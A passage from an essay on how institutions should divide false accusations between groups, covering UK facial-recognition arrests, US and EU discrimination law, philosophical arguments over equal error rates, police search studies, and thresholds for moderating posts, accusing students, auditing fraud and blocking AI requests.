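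The police defended the lower threshold by pointing out that trained staff check every match. In January 2026, officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer, for a burglary in a town more than 100 miles from his home, after a face-matching system suggested him. The system had his photograph from a 2021 arrest, after which police released him without charge. He spent 10 hours in a cell. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that Thames Valley Police acknowledged that bias in the software may have contributed to the arrest. The force denied racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves, but that check had failed to catch the error.

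### A replacement that may avoid the trade-off

The government has bought new software from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's tests, the software found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds. If it performs that well on real images, police can have equal error rates without losing leads. Some of the old disparity may have been avoidable, since the police's Cognitec software dates from 2020 and Cognitec has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

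Police won't necessarily use the settings that produced good results. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to stay within the range that showed no significant bias. That month, Jones told Parliament that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces. The new software still had to undergo operational testing.

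In November 2026, the UK police inspectorate found that the police's retrospective facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and that they need more evidence before arresting someone. Better software can still be unfair. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that demographic gaps persist in the US government's tests of current systems that compare two photographs.

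### Group thresholds in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more without adequate justification. A separate threshold for Black people is disparate treatment even if it is meant to equalize error rates, while a single threshold that produces unequal error rates is at most disparate impact.

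The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause makes it very risky for a tax office, a police force or a public university to set different thresholds by race. Courts allow government to classify people by race only if the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Unequal impact alone doesn't violate the clause. Private companies face other limits, including a federal ban on intentional racial discrimination in contracts. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

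Measuring error rates by group is much safer legally, because an audit doesn't change how anyone is treated. Acting on the results can be riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before they give it. An institution therefore takes less legal risk if it tests and improves its software before using it than if it changes people's results afterwards.

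In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organizations that receive its funding, which include many police forces. The order can't repeal laws passed by Congress, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, and it doesn't prohibit companies from auditing their systems. But the order makes federal action over unequal error rates less likely, and using racial thresholds to correct them is still legally risky.

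Methods like Brown and Russell's fall between these categories. Their network never receives a person's race, but they explain that it implicitly uses demographic information contained in face embeddings. Courts have not settled whether such an adjustment counts as treating people differently by race.

### Sensitive data in EU law

EU law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. In areas such as employment, education and social protection, an institution can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Setting different thresholds by ethnic origin would normally be direct discrimination, which is much harder to defend, although EU law leaves some room for measures that compensate for disadvantage. Accurate statistics are not always enough to justify different treatment. In the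 *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices based on actuarial data.

Testing for bias between groups requires data on who belongs to each group, but the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This prohibition does not cover sex or age, so institutions can audit for differences by sex or age more easily than by ethnicity.

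An exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, such as exam monitors, to process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In its original form, the exception doesn't cover a university that uses an outside company's monitor, or a platform whose moderation software isn't classed as high-risk.

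In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organizations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. It also proposed weakening the requirement for high-risk systems from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that widen the exception but restore "strictly necessary".

The exception helps an institution check whether its system misreads a group, and it can support retraining or better evidence. It is a poor basis for setting separate thresholds for each group, because the institution would have to keep using each person's ethnicity after the bias had been corrected. An institution that wanted separate thresholds would need another exception under data protection law and a defense against a direct discrimination claim.

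## Do innocent people have a claim to equal error rates?

The law limits what institutions may do about unequal error rates, but it doesn't settle whether those rates wrong innocent people. Several philosophers and statisticians argue that unequal rates don't wrong them, as long as a score means the same thing in every group. On the other side, a legal scholar treats an unequal balance of errors as a sign of possible unfairness, and a group of economists and computer scientists has shown that equal error rates can minimize crime under strict assumptions. Much of the dispute is about whether an institution may accuse someone on weaker evidence because other members of that person's group break the rule more often.

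### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend using the same threshold for everyone. The moral case for this has three premises:

1. An institution that doesn't know who is guilty can act only on the probability of guilt.
2. A false accusation does the same harm in every group, and so does a missed violation.
3. Fairness means weighing the same risk of the same harm in the same way for everyone.

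If all three are true, the institution should flag people at the same probability of guilt, whatever their group. Error rates will still differ if risk is distributed differently in each group. To equalize them, the institution would have to flag one person and spare another who is equally likely to be guilty. Goel recommends treating "similarly risky people similarly" in a talk abstract posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, but concedes that this doesn't suit every case.

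The premise about equal harm is the easiest to doubt. Long defends a similar view in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) but accepts that jail before trial may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities. That could justify a higher threshold for them. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation in one group and nineteen times as bad in another, the thresholds should be 90% and 95%. He adds that each needless detention may do more harm in a community where many other innocent people are in jail. The false-positive rate would then matter, but only because it affects how much harm each error does.

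### Filbert's grade

Long also argues against equal false-positive rates. He imagines a teacher grading papers from two sections, each with 30 students. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher's Bs are right 80% of the time in both sections. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, of which 2 are wrong, and section 2 gets 20, of which 4 are wrong. The share of A papers that wrongly get a B is therefore 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2. Filbert, who wrote one of the A papers in section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

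Long thinks Filbert can object to the mistake itself, but can't complain that he was treated unfairly as a member of his section. The teacher graded both sections the same way, and a B in either section had a 20% chance of being wrong, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long argues that someone with no reason to prefer another group can't complain of unfair treatment as a member of their own. And if no one in a group has that complaint, the gap in error rates does not make the procedure unfair to the group.

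Whether Long is right depends on why the teacher misjudged so many more A papers in section 2, which the example doesn't explain. If the A papers in that section were closer to the borderline, Filbert's paper would have received a B in either section, and Long is right. But if the teacher was quicker to give a B in section 2 because it had more weak students, the same paper might have earned an A in section 1, and Filbert would have a good reason to wish he had been there.

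Enforcement can resemble either version. Suppose that 1% of students in group A cheat and 2% in group B, and that cheating leaves the same traces in both groups. For a student in group A to be 50% likely to have cheated, the evidence must be 99 times as likely to come from a cheater as from an honest student. In group B, 49 times is enough. If the institution uses the same 50% threshold for both groups, it can therefore accuse honest students in group B on evidence about half as strong as it needs in group A.

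Long could reply that everyone at the threshold has the same 50% chance of being innocent, and that this is the risk that matters. That is the risk from the institution's perspective. Honest students know they did not cheat, so they have more reason to care about how often the system flags people like them. Neither perspective is mistaken, so arithmetic alone can't resolve the dispute.

Long's second argument is about what equal false-positive rates would require. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1 just because section 2 had more B papers. And if officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of arrest, they would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants. Defenders of equal error rates can answer the COMPAS example by limiting their claim to accusations and other harms, since a mistaken payment doesn't harm the recipient, but the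 grading example is harder to dismiss.

Long suggests that equal error rates seem fair because people are thinking of lotteries. If organizers know that 150 people are fit for a trip but must leave out 30, each should have the same one-in-five chance of being left out. An enforcement agency can't hold a lottery among innocent people because it doesn't know who they are. But it can estimate its false-positive rates from audits and choose thresholds that make them equal, so Long is wrong to call the goal incoherent. His better objection is that equalizing the rates increases the total harm from errors if the original threshold already struck the right balance.

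### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example in which the groups have equal base rates. Each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 75% and 8 have coins labeled 12.5%. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 60% and 10 have coins labeled 40%. The table shows the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, counting heads as a violation.

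| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden argues that this algorithm is perfectly fair, since it uses only the relevant information and ignores which room people are in. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equal false-positive rates and equal predictive value. A fair algorithm can't violate a necessary condition of fairness, so none of those ten criteria is necessary. Only calibration could still be necessary, because the algorithm satisfies it, with a score of 60% meaning the same thing in either room.

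Critics reply that people differ from coins in ways that matter morally. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), a summary of a paper Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, argues that morally distinct types of predictions call for different fairness constraints. Hedden agrees that the rooms in his example are unlike races or genders, which have a history of oppression and influence people's lives, but he answers that a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that criterion.

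That answer is logically sound, but it is compatible with a more modest claim about real groups. Large groups formed at random would have almost the same mix of coins, so their error rates would hardly differ. A lasting gap between large groups therefore suggests that membership is somehow connected to the evidence. Hedden himself accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, even though they don't amount to it.

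The example also leaves out a complaint that innocent people often have, that the institution settled for weak evidence. An honest student in a group that the system judges inaccurately can make this complaint, because better evidence could often show whether a student cheated. The complaint does not arise in the example because no one can predict a coin toss better than by using an accurate label.

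Some philosophers also doubt that calibration deserves its special status. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't consider an employer's judgments unfairly biased just because they are uncalibrated, and that we should judge algorithms the same way. If so, an institution could in principle correct unequal false-positive rates even if doing so made its system less calibrated.

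Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, and he leaves open what institutions should do with them. He compares a fair algorithm to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers more. A city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes to compensate. Similarly, an institution could keep a calibrated score and use different thresholds for different groups. His argument is a weaker defense of unequal flags than of unequal scores, because a flag is already a step towards treating someone as a suspect.

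### Belief and treatment

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. If flags have the same positive predictive value in every group, officials can trust a flag equally whichever group the person belongs to. But fairness usually concerns how officials treat people, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so equal predictive value does not directly measure fair treatment.

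Her invented example of two groups, Greens and Blues, exaggerates the pattern in COMPAS. High-risk ratings are about equally reliable for both groups, but the test wrongly rates 59% of harmless Greens as high risk and only 8% of harmless Blues. Among people who reoffend, it misses 9% of Greens and 58% of Blues.

Hellman thinks such a difference in the balance between false positives and false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the test may compound an earlier injustice. She does not say the difference is unfair in itself.

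Her caution is justified, because the balance can differ even when everyone faces the same threshold. In Hedden's room A, the false-positive rate is three times the false-negative rate, while in room B the two are equal. The comparison also depends on whether one uses numbers of errors or error rates, and Hellman describes her measure both ways. In the earlier example, two groups have base rates of 1% and 2%, half of the flags are correct, and the system catches 80% of violators. In both groups, it wrongly flags four innocent people for every violator it misses, but the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate is twice as high in the second group.

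The line between belief and treatment is also less sharp than Hellman suggests, because a mistaken belief can lead directly to unequal treatment. Long points out that judges who apply one cutoff to a miscalibrated score will unknowingly jail members of one group at a lower probability of rearrest than members of another.

Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the algorithm more accurate. She suggests letting it use race to decide which other facts are informative. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people, and an algorithm that can't use race may count it against both. Using race this way would treat the groups differently to judge each person more accurately, and wouldn't require separate thresholds for each group.

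### Paying for what others did

The most direct argument for equal error rates starts from the fact that innocent people can't control what others in their group do. If it is unfair to face a greater risk of accusation because of something you can't control, an innocent person has a complaint when the group's base rate raises that risk. Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, acknowledge this concern about police who search one race more often because doing so finds more drugs. Even if the officers have no prejudice, they are more likely to search innocent drivers of that race.

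This argument supports a right to the same standard of evidence, which isn't always the same as a right to equal error rates. Long describes a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall, whose organizers can measure only people's stride length. Among people short enough to go safely, they might wrongly exclude 20% of women and 50% of men, because men tend to have longer strides. But they would treat a man and a woman with the same stride alike, so the man isn't penalized for other men's height. Equal standards of evidence produce equal error rates only if the evidence is distributed the same way among innocent people in every group, and among violators in every group.

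Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose a text detector wrongly flags 1% of honest women who write in their first language and 3% of those who write in a second. For honest men, the figures are 3% and 1%. If these four groups are the same size, the false-positive rate is 2% for women overall, and also for men, first-language writers and second-language writers. An audit by sex or by language would find no difference, although a woman writing in a second language is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one writing in her first.

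If innocent people are divided into smaller and smaller groups, each group eventually contains one person, whose false-positive rate in a single round of checks is either 0% or 100%. A system that wrongly flags some innocent people and not others therefore cannot equalize the rate across every possible group. Anyone who demands equal rates must say which groups count and why.

A plausible reply is that race, sex and disability count because many institutions have often treated people unfairly on these grounds, and each new false accusation adds to that unfair treatment. Hedden's rooms have no such history. But then an innocent person's claim rests partly on past disadvantage rather than on innocence alone, so an equally innocent person from a group without that history has a weaker claim.

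Innocent people also have complaints that don't depend on comparisons between groups. Long accepts that anyone can object to a procedure that exposes people to more risk of error than necessary, even if it treats all groups alike. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so any assessment must consider the organization that uses it. An innocent person who can quickly clear up a false flag may be better off than one who is less likely to be falsely flagged but has no chance to respond.

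### Equal error rates as a deterrent

The arguments so far take people's behavior as given. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, ask which rule would lead the fewest people to offend. In their model, a person compares two options. Someone who offends gains a benefit b but risks a penalty k, with a probability equal to the detection rate D. Someone who doesn't offend has a legal alternative worth w, such as a job, but may still receive the penalty by mistake, with a probability equal to the false-positive rate F. The person offends if

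b − kD ≥ w − kF,

which can be rearranged as

(b − w)/k ≥ D − F.

The left side is the extra gain from offending as a share of the penalty, and the right side is how much offending increases the chance of punishment. Suppose the extra gain is worth 30% of the penalty. A system that catches 80% of violators and wrongly punishes 1% of innocent people deters the person, because offending raises the chance of punishment by 79 percentage points. If the system wrongly punished 60% of innocent people, offending would raise that chance by only 20 points, and the person would offend. False positives weaken deterrence because people who expect to be punished anyway risk less by offending.

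Groups may offend at different rates because they differ in their legal opportunities and in how much a penalty hurts them. But in each group, crime falls as D − F rises, where D is a violator's chance of being punished and F is an innocent person's. To minimize crime, a court should therefore maximize D − F in every group, which it does by punishing whenever a violator would be more likely than an innocent person to produce the evidence. This rule doesn't depend on the base rate. If the distribution of evidence for violators is the same in both groups, and so is the distribution for innocent people, the groups will have the same best threshold and the same error rates. The positive predictive value will still differ if the groups continue to offend at different rates.

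Under a common threshold on the probability of guilt, by contrast, offending would raise the chance of punishment more in some groups than in others. In the earlier example of four remedies, scores follow bell curves that average 0 for innocent people and 2 for violators. If the base rates are 1% and 2% and the court punishes anyone more likely guilty than not, offending raises the chance of punishment by about 10 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second. With the crime-minimizing threshold, a score of 1, offending raises it by 68 points in both groups.

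But that threshold also wrongly punishes 16% of innocent people. The court in the model aims only to reduce crime, so it counts punishing an innocent person as bad only because doing so weakens deterrence. If the court also counted the harm to that person, the best threshold would generally depend on each group's base rate and on how strongly its members respond to the threat of punishment, and equal error rates might no longer be best. The result supports equal error rates as a means of reducing crime, which is a weak basis for saying that innocent people are entitled to them.

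### When the evidence differs between groups

Jung and colleagues list three conditions for their result:

1. People respond rationally to the rule.
2. The court sees evidence about each group equally often.
3. Among people who behave the same way, the evidence doesn't depend on their group.

They think the second and third are unlikely to hold exactly. The first is also demanding, because it requires people to have some idea of their own group's error rates, which institutions rarely publish.

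Jung and colleagues relax the condition about seeing evidence equally often by adding police who decide how often to inspect each group. They find that equal error rates among the people inspected still minimize crime. But innocent people in the group that police inspect more often face a greater risk of punishment.

The result fails if the evidence is better for one group than for another. If the system misreads innocent members of a second group, so that they average a score of 0.5 rather than 0, as in the example of four remedies, the best threshold for that group is 1.25. That threshold catches 77% of violators and wrongly punishes 23% of innocent people, compared with 84% and 16% in the first group. The policy that minimizes crime then has unequal error rates, and equalizing either rate would increase crime.

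Equalizing the deterrent, D − F, would be even worse in this example. The court can achieve a deterrent of at most 55 points in the second group, so it would have to weaken the first group's from 68 points to 55. For bell curves like these, Jung and colleagues prove that equalizing either error rate leads to less crime than equalizing D − F.

They conclude from these failures that when error rates differ, either the threshold is poorly chosen or something is wrong earlier in the process, such as unequal inspections or evidence that works less well for one group. They therefore recommend looking for these causes before adjusting the classifier.

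### Equal hit rates in police searches

Economists studied similar questions about police long before the dispute over COMPAS. Knowles and colleagues asked whether police in Maryland searched Black drivers more often out of prejudice or to find more drugs. In their model, officers choose whom to search, and drivers weigh the risk of a search when deciding whether to carry drugs. If searches of one group succeeded more often, unprejudiced officers would search that group more, and its members would respond by carrying drugs less often. Searches would eventually be equally successful in every group, even if officers searched one group far more. A lower success rate, or hit rate, in one group would suggest that officers were willing to search its members with less reason to suspect them.

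They applied this test to nearly 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 between 1995 and 1999. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. The results were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers but suggested prejudice against Hispanic drivers, although only 97 of the searches involved them.

The hit rate is the positive predictive value of a decision to search, so the test reveals little about innocent people's risk of being searched. Knowles and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Black drivers made up 18% of motorists on the highway but 80% of those searched, so a Black driver was about 18 times as likely to be searched as another driver. If the hit rates and the shares of drivers carrying drugs were similar for both groups, the ratio was roughly the same for innocent drivers. A police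 force could pass the test for prejudice and still conduct almost all of its needless searches on one group.

Knowles and colleagues called an outcome fair if police searched people of different races at the same rate when their other observable characteristics were the same. They didn't define fairness as equal hit rates. In *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, Persico (2002) likewise defines fair policing as policing both groups with the same intensity, and works out when moving towards it would reduce crime.

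Whether fairer policing reduces crime depends on how people respond to it. Suppose that moving 100 searches from the more heavily policed group to the other leads 10 more people to offend in the first group but deters 15 in the second. Total crime falls, even though searches in the first group may have been finding more offenders. Officers who want as many successful searches as possible have no reason to make that change, because preventing a crime doesn't add to their count. If the change instead led 15 more people to offend in the first group and deterred only 10 in the second, fairer policing would increase crime.

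Evidence from Texas suggests that police can equalize search rates without making searches less productive. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, found that highway troopers who searched more drivers were about as likely to find contraband in each search as those who searched fewer. They conclude that troopers could search all racial groups at the same rate without conducting more searches overall or finding less contraband. This estimate assumes that drivers wouldn't change their behavior in response, which is the effect Persico models.

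### Errors that no one defends

Almost all of these writers object to gaps caused by scores that mean different things in different groups, or by records that misrepresent what people did. Hedden thinks uncalibrated scores seem to treat people differently because of their group. Long says that if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, judges who read COMPAS scores as the risk of reoffending are using a miscalibrated measure that should be corrected. Hellman gives biased data as a reason to take unequal errors seriously, and Corbett-Davies and Goel consider biased labels a grave problem for the calibrated scores they favor. Jung and colleagues consider evidence that depends on a person's group undesirable in itself. The economic models of police searches don't address such errors, because they assume a search reveals the truth.

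The agreement doesn't extend to evidence that is accurate on average but less informative for one group. Suppose an exam monitor often loses track of darker faces. Even if its maker calibrated its scores, the monitor would still be worse at telling honest students from cheats among students with darker skin. Under Hedden's argument, the honest students in that group have no complaint against the scores themselves, since people in room B are also harder to predict. Hellman would look for more accurate evidence, and Jung and colleagues would examine why the monitor tracks some students less reliably. For Long, the students could object if the monitor exposed them to more risk than necessary, or if someone had chosen it to make them worse off.

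## Which errors can each kind of enforcement defend?

An institution can defend more false positives when a flag leads to a brief check than when it leads to a punishment. How many more depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Legal scholars have long used a simple formula that compares these harms to interpret the criminal standard of proof. The formula applies to one person at a time, but an institution also has to decide how its errors may fall on different groups. The most defensible rule for this differs among removing posts, accusing students, investigating claims and blocking requests to AI models.

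### The cost rule

Suppose there is a probability p that a person has broken a rule. Acting against an innocent person does harm C_FP, and leaving a violator alone does harm C_FN. As with blocking AI requests, acting does less harm than doing nothing if p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, or

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If wronging an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing a violator, the threshold for acting is a 10/11 (91%) probability of a violation. If the institution makes only a light check that does a fifth as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold is 0.2/1.2 (17%).

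C_FN includes only the harm that acting would prevent. Removing a threatening post a week after everyone has read it prevents little harm, so it requires more certainty than removing one that has just appeared.

Some legal scholars object that the rule ignores the benefits of correct decisions. Pi, Parisi and Luppi reply in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2019) that the harm of a false conviction is already the lost benefit of a correct acquittal, so adding that benefit separately would count it twice.

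### Blackstone's ratio

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Two other English jurists, Matthew Hale and John Fortescue, proposed five and twenty. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91%. The threshold is 83% for Hale's ratio and 95% for Fortescue's. An American judge made the same conversion in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), but courts still refuse to give jurors a number.

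As Pi and colleagues explain, Blackstone's sentence may compare how bad the two mistakes are or describe how often each should happen. Only the first meaning leads to a 91% threshold. Suppose 10,000 of a million exam sittings involve cheating, and a system with a 91% threshold flags 100 sittings, 95 correctly. It misses 9,905 cheats and wrongly flags 5 honest students, a ratio of about 2,000 to 1.

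A target for the ratio of mistakes would also create a strange incentive, because an agency could reach ten to one by catching fewer violators, without punishing any fewer innocent people. Pi and colleagues also prefer the first meaning because researchers can investigate how much harm each mistake does. But Blackstone's principle accepts more false acquittals and more errors overall in order to reduce false convictions, according to *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*.

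### Why a score that justifies a look can't support a sanction

Suppose 100 people each have a 17% chance of having broken a rule, so about 17 of them broke it and 83 didn't. A light check on all of them does about as much harm as it prevents. Punishing all of them instead would do almost 50 times as much harm as it prevented, if a wrongful punishment is ten times as bad as a missed violation.

Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that a judge should never find someone guilty when the probability of guilt is 50% or less, because a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal. Both are unjust, but a false conviction also imposes a punishment that the person doesn't deserve. His threshold rises with the severity of the punishment. Using Dutch maximum sentences and an illustrative scale of severity, he gets 91% for murder and 57% for shoplifting.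 On this view, a 17% threshold can justify looking into a case but not punishing someone.

Checking people may also do more harm than it seems to, because some innocent people who are checked will later be punished. Kaplow (2013) points out in *Multistage Adjudication* that an investigation can ruin lives even when the case has no merit. He finds that an early stage may need a stricter rule if a later stage imposes liability too readily.

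The cost rule shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a missed violation does 1 unit of harm, a light check 0.2 and a wrongful punishment 10. Suppose also that reviewers catch every real violator and no one appeals. If reviewers uphold a share u of false flags, each false flag does expected harm of 0.2 + 10u. The threshold for a check is 17% if reviewers uphold no false flags and 41% if they uphold 5%. It rises to 76% if they uphold 29%, as Duolingo's proctors did with fake alerts even under improved guidelines. An institution therefore can't choose a threshold for checks until it knows how often its reviewers uphold false flags.

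### Statistics about other people

A very high probability of guilt may not justify a sanction if it comes from facts about other people. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a thought experiment in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nothing shows which prisoner took no part. A prisoner chosen at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict on that basis.

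Philosophers disagree about why. Some distinguish evidence about an individual from statistics about a group, but critics reply that all evidence places a person in some group, such as people who match a witness's description. Some American courts have accepted a DNA match from a database search as enough evidence by itself. According to the Encyclopedia, Dahlman's explanation is that convictions based only on group statistics give people no added reason to obey the law, because those convictions don't depend on what anyone did.

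That explanation fits automated enforcement well. If a detector flags a student because people who write in a similar style often use AI, the student can't reduce the risk by being honest. The objection is weaker when the flag leads only to a review that can produce new evidence about the student. A teacher learns little by rereading the flagged essay but may learn a lot by asking the student to explain it.

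Günther proposes a way to keep group statistics out of verdicts. A judge who requires a 90% probability of guilt to convict should start every trial by assuming a 10% probability. The judge then convicts only if the evidence is at least 81 times as likely under guilt as under innocence. Everyone faces the same standard of evidence, even if other members of their group offend more often.

This standard is too weak for mass screening. Evidence of that strength gives only a 45% probability of guilt in a group where 1% of people are violators, and 62% where 2% are. To reach 91% in the first group, the evidence must be 990 times as likely to come from a violator as from a non-violator. An institution could require evidence this strong for both groups. Punished people in the second group would then be about 95% likely to be guilty. This rule would miss more violators in that group than requiring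 a 91% probability of guilt in both groups would, but it would never punish anyone on weaker evidence because of what others in their group did.

### Five rules for dividing errors between groups

The earlier example of four remedies helps compare the main rules. Two groups each have 100,000 members, 1% of whom are violators, but the software mistakes some harmless behavior in group B for evidence of a violation.

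| Rule | Innocent people flagged, A / B | Violators caught, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all (a 7% chance of a violation) | 2.3% / 1.9% | 50% / 28% |
| Equalized odds | 2.3% / 2.3% | 31% / 31% |
| Equal false-positive rates only | 2.3% / 2.3% | 50% / 31% |
| False-positive cap of 1% in every group | 1.0% / 1.0% | 37% / 20% |
| Least harm to the worst-off group (same raw score for both) | 0.5% / 1.9% | 28% / 28% |

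Using one threshold treats equally risky people alike and minimizes total harm, provided that the scores are calibrated and each mistake does the same harm in both groups. But it misses most of group B's violators, and their victims bear the harm. Equalized odds gives innocent people and victims the same protection in both groups, but here it only makes detection in group A worse.

Equal false-positive rates protect innocent people in both groups equally without that loss. But the rule doesn't limit how high the rates can be, so a system that flagged 20% of innocent people in each group would satisfy it. Jabarian and Imas proposed a cap on the false-positive rate for text detectors as a whole. Applying a cap to every group would limit each innocent person's risk of being flagged, but the system would miss more violators.

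The last rule is minimax group fairness, which minimizes the harm to whichever group fares worst. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, train a model for it in rounds, giving more weight after each round to the groups with the largest errors. The final system chooses at random among the models from all the rounds. The method requires people's group membership during training but not when making decisions, and the groups may overlap.

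The minimax rule never raises one group's errors merely to match another's. On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues' minimax model had an error rate of about 32.5% for the worst-off group and as low as 29.5% for others. A model that equalized the rates had error rates of 38% to 39% in every group. These rates were measured on the training data, so they may not hold for new defendants.

Minimax fairness can leave open how the system treats everyone except the worst-off group. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends it by selecting, from the models that are best for the worst-off group, those that are best for the next worst-off, and so on.

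The rule also fails badly if it counts all errors equally and violations are rare. In the example above, a system that never flagged anyone would be wrong about only 1% of people, so minimizing unweighted errors in group B would mean catching only about 1% of its violators. The institution has to weight the two kinds of error before applying the rule. In the last row of the table, a miss counts about 13 times as much as a false flag, which makes 7% the right threshold.

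### Matching the rule to the use

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also think the right criterion depends on the decision. They suggest that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a test that triggers a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention. Similarly, Canada's rules for its federal government's automated decisions sort systems into four levels, partly by how reversible the effects are and how vulnerable the affected people are, and impose stricter duties at higher levels.

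The next table applies these considerations to four kinds of enforcement.

| Action | Harm of a false positive | Who bears missed violations | Group base rates | Most defensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a post | Moderate; an appeal may come too late | People the post attacks | Mostly assumed | Least harm to the worst-off group |
| Accusing a student | Severe and hard to undo | Other students; people who rely on grades | Assumed | Cap for every group |
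| Opening a fraud investigation | From a day's delay to months without income | Taxpayers | Measurable with random audits | One threshold if measured; otherwise a cap |
| Blocking an AI request | Usually small, but repeated for some users | Victims of an attack | Unknown | One low threshold, checked for the worst-off group |

When a platform removes posts, both kinds of mistake can hurt the same people. Separate thresholds for each dialect could therefore leave some speakers with more abuse. Requiring equalized odds could make moderation in English as poor as it is in Hindi. Minimizing the combined harm to the worst-served group avoids both problems and directs effort to the languages where the software performs worst. A platform can also reduce the harm of a mistake by covering a doubtful post with a warning until someone reviews it. Suspending an account requires much stronger evidence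 than hiding a post.

An accusation of cheating can harm a student for years, while the harm of a missed cheat is spread across many people. No one has reliable cheating rates by race, disability or first language, so a university could not justify assuming that second-language writers cheat more and accusing honest ones on weaker evidence. Capping the rate at which honest students in each group come under suspicion requires no such assumption. Punishing a student still requires separate evidence that meets a threshold like Blackstone's.

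The case for a single threshold is strongest in fraud investigation, because an agency can measure real violation rates by auditing people at random, as the IRS does. The threshold should also depend on the amount at stake. If a needless audit does as much harm as losing $500, the cost rule requires a 50% probability of a violation before auditing a suspected underpayment of $500, but only about 5% for one of $10,000. Where an agency has no random audits, unequal error rates may come from biased records, and a cap is safer until it has better data. Darapaneni and colleagues' suggestion about second looks is hard to apply when an agency freezes people's income during an investigation. Continuing to pay them would make each false positive less harmful and so justify investigating more people.

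For AI models, a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, so a company can defend blocking many harmless requests. A cap on false alarms as strict as the one for students could stop it from catching the most dangerous users. But small harms add up for people who are wrongly blocked again and again, such as virologists, and giving them verified access is better than raising the threshold for everyone. The danger also doesn't excuse a classifier like HaloGuard, which misses more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones in some languages, because a better classifier could protect both users and potential victims. Closing an account is a sanction, so it requires much stronger evidence than the low score that can justify a block.

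### People disagree about the costs

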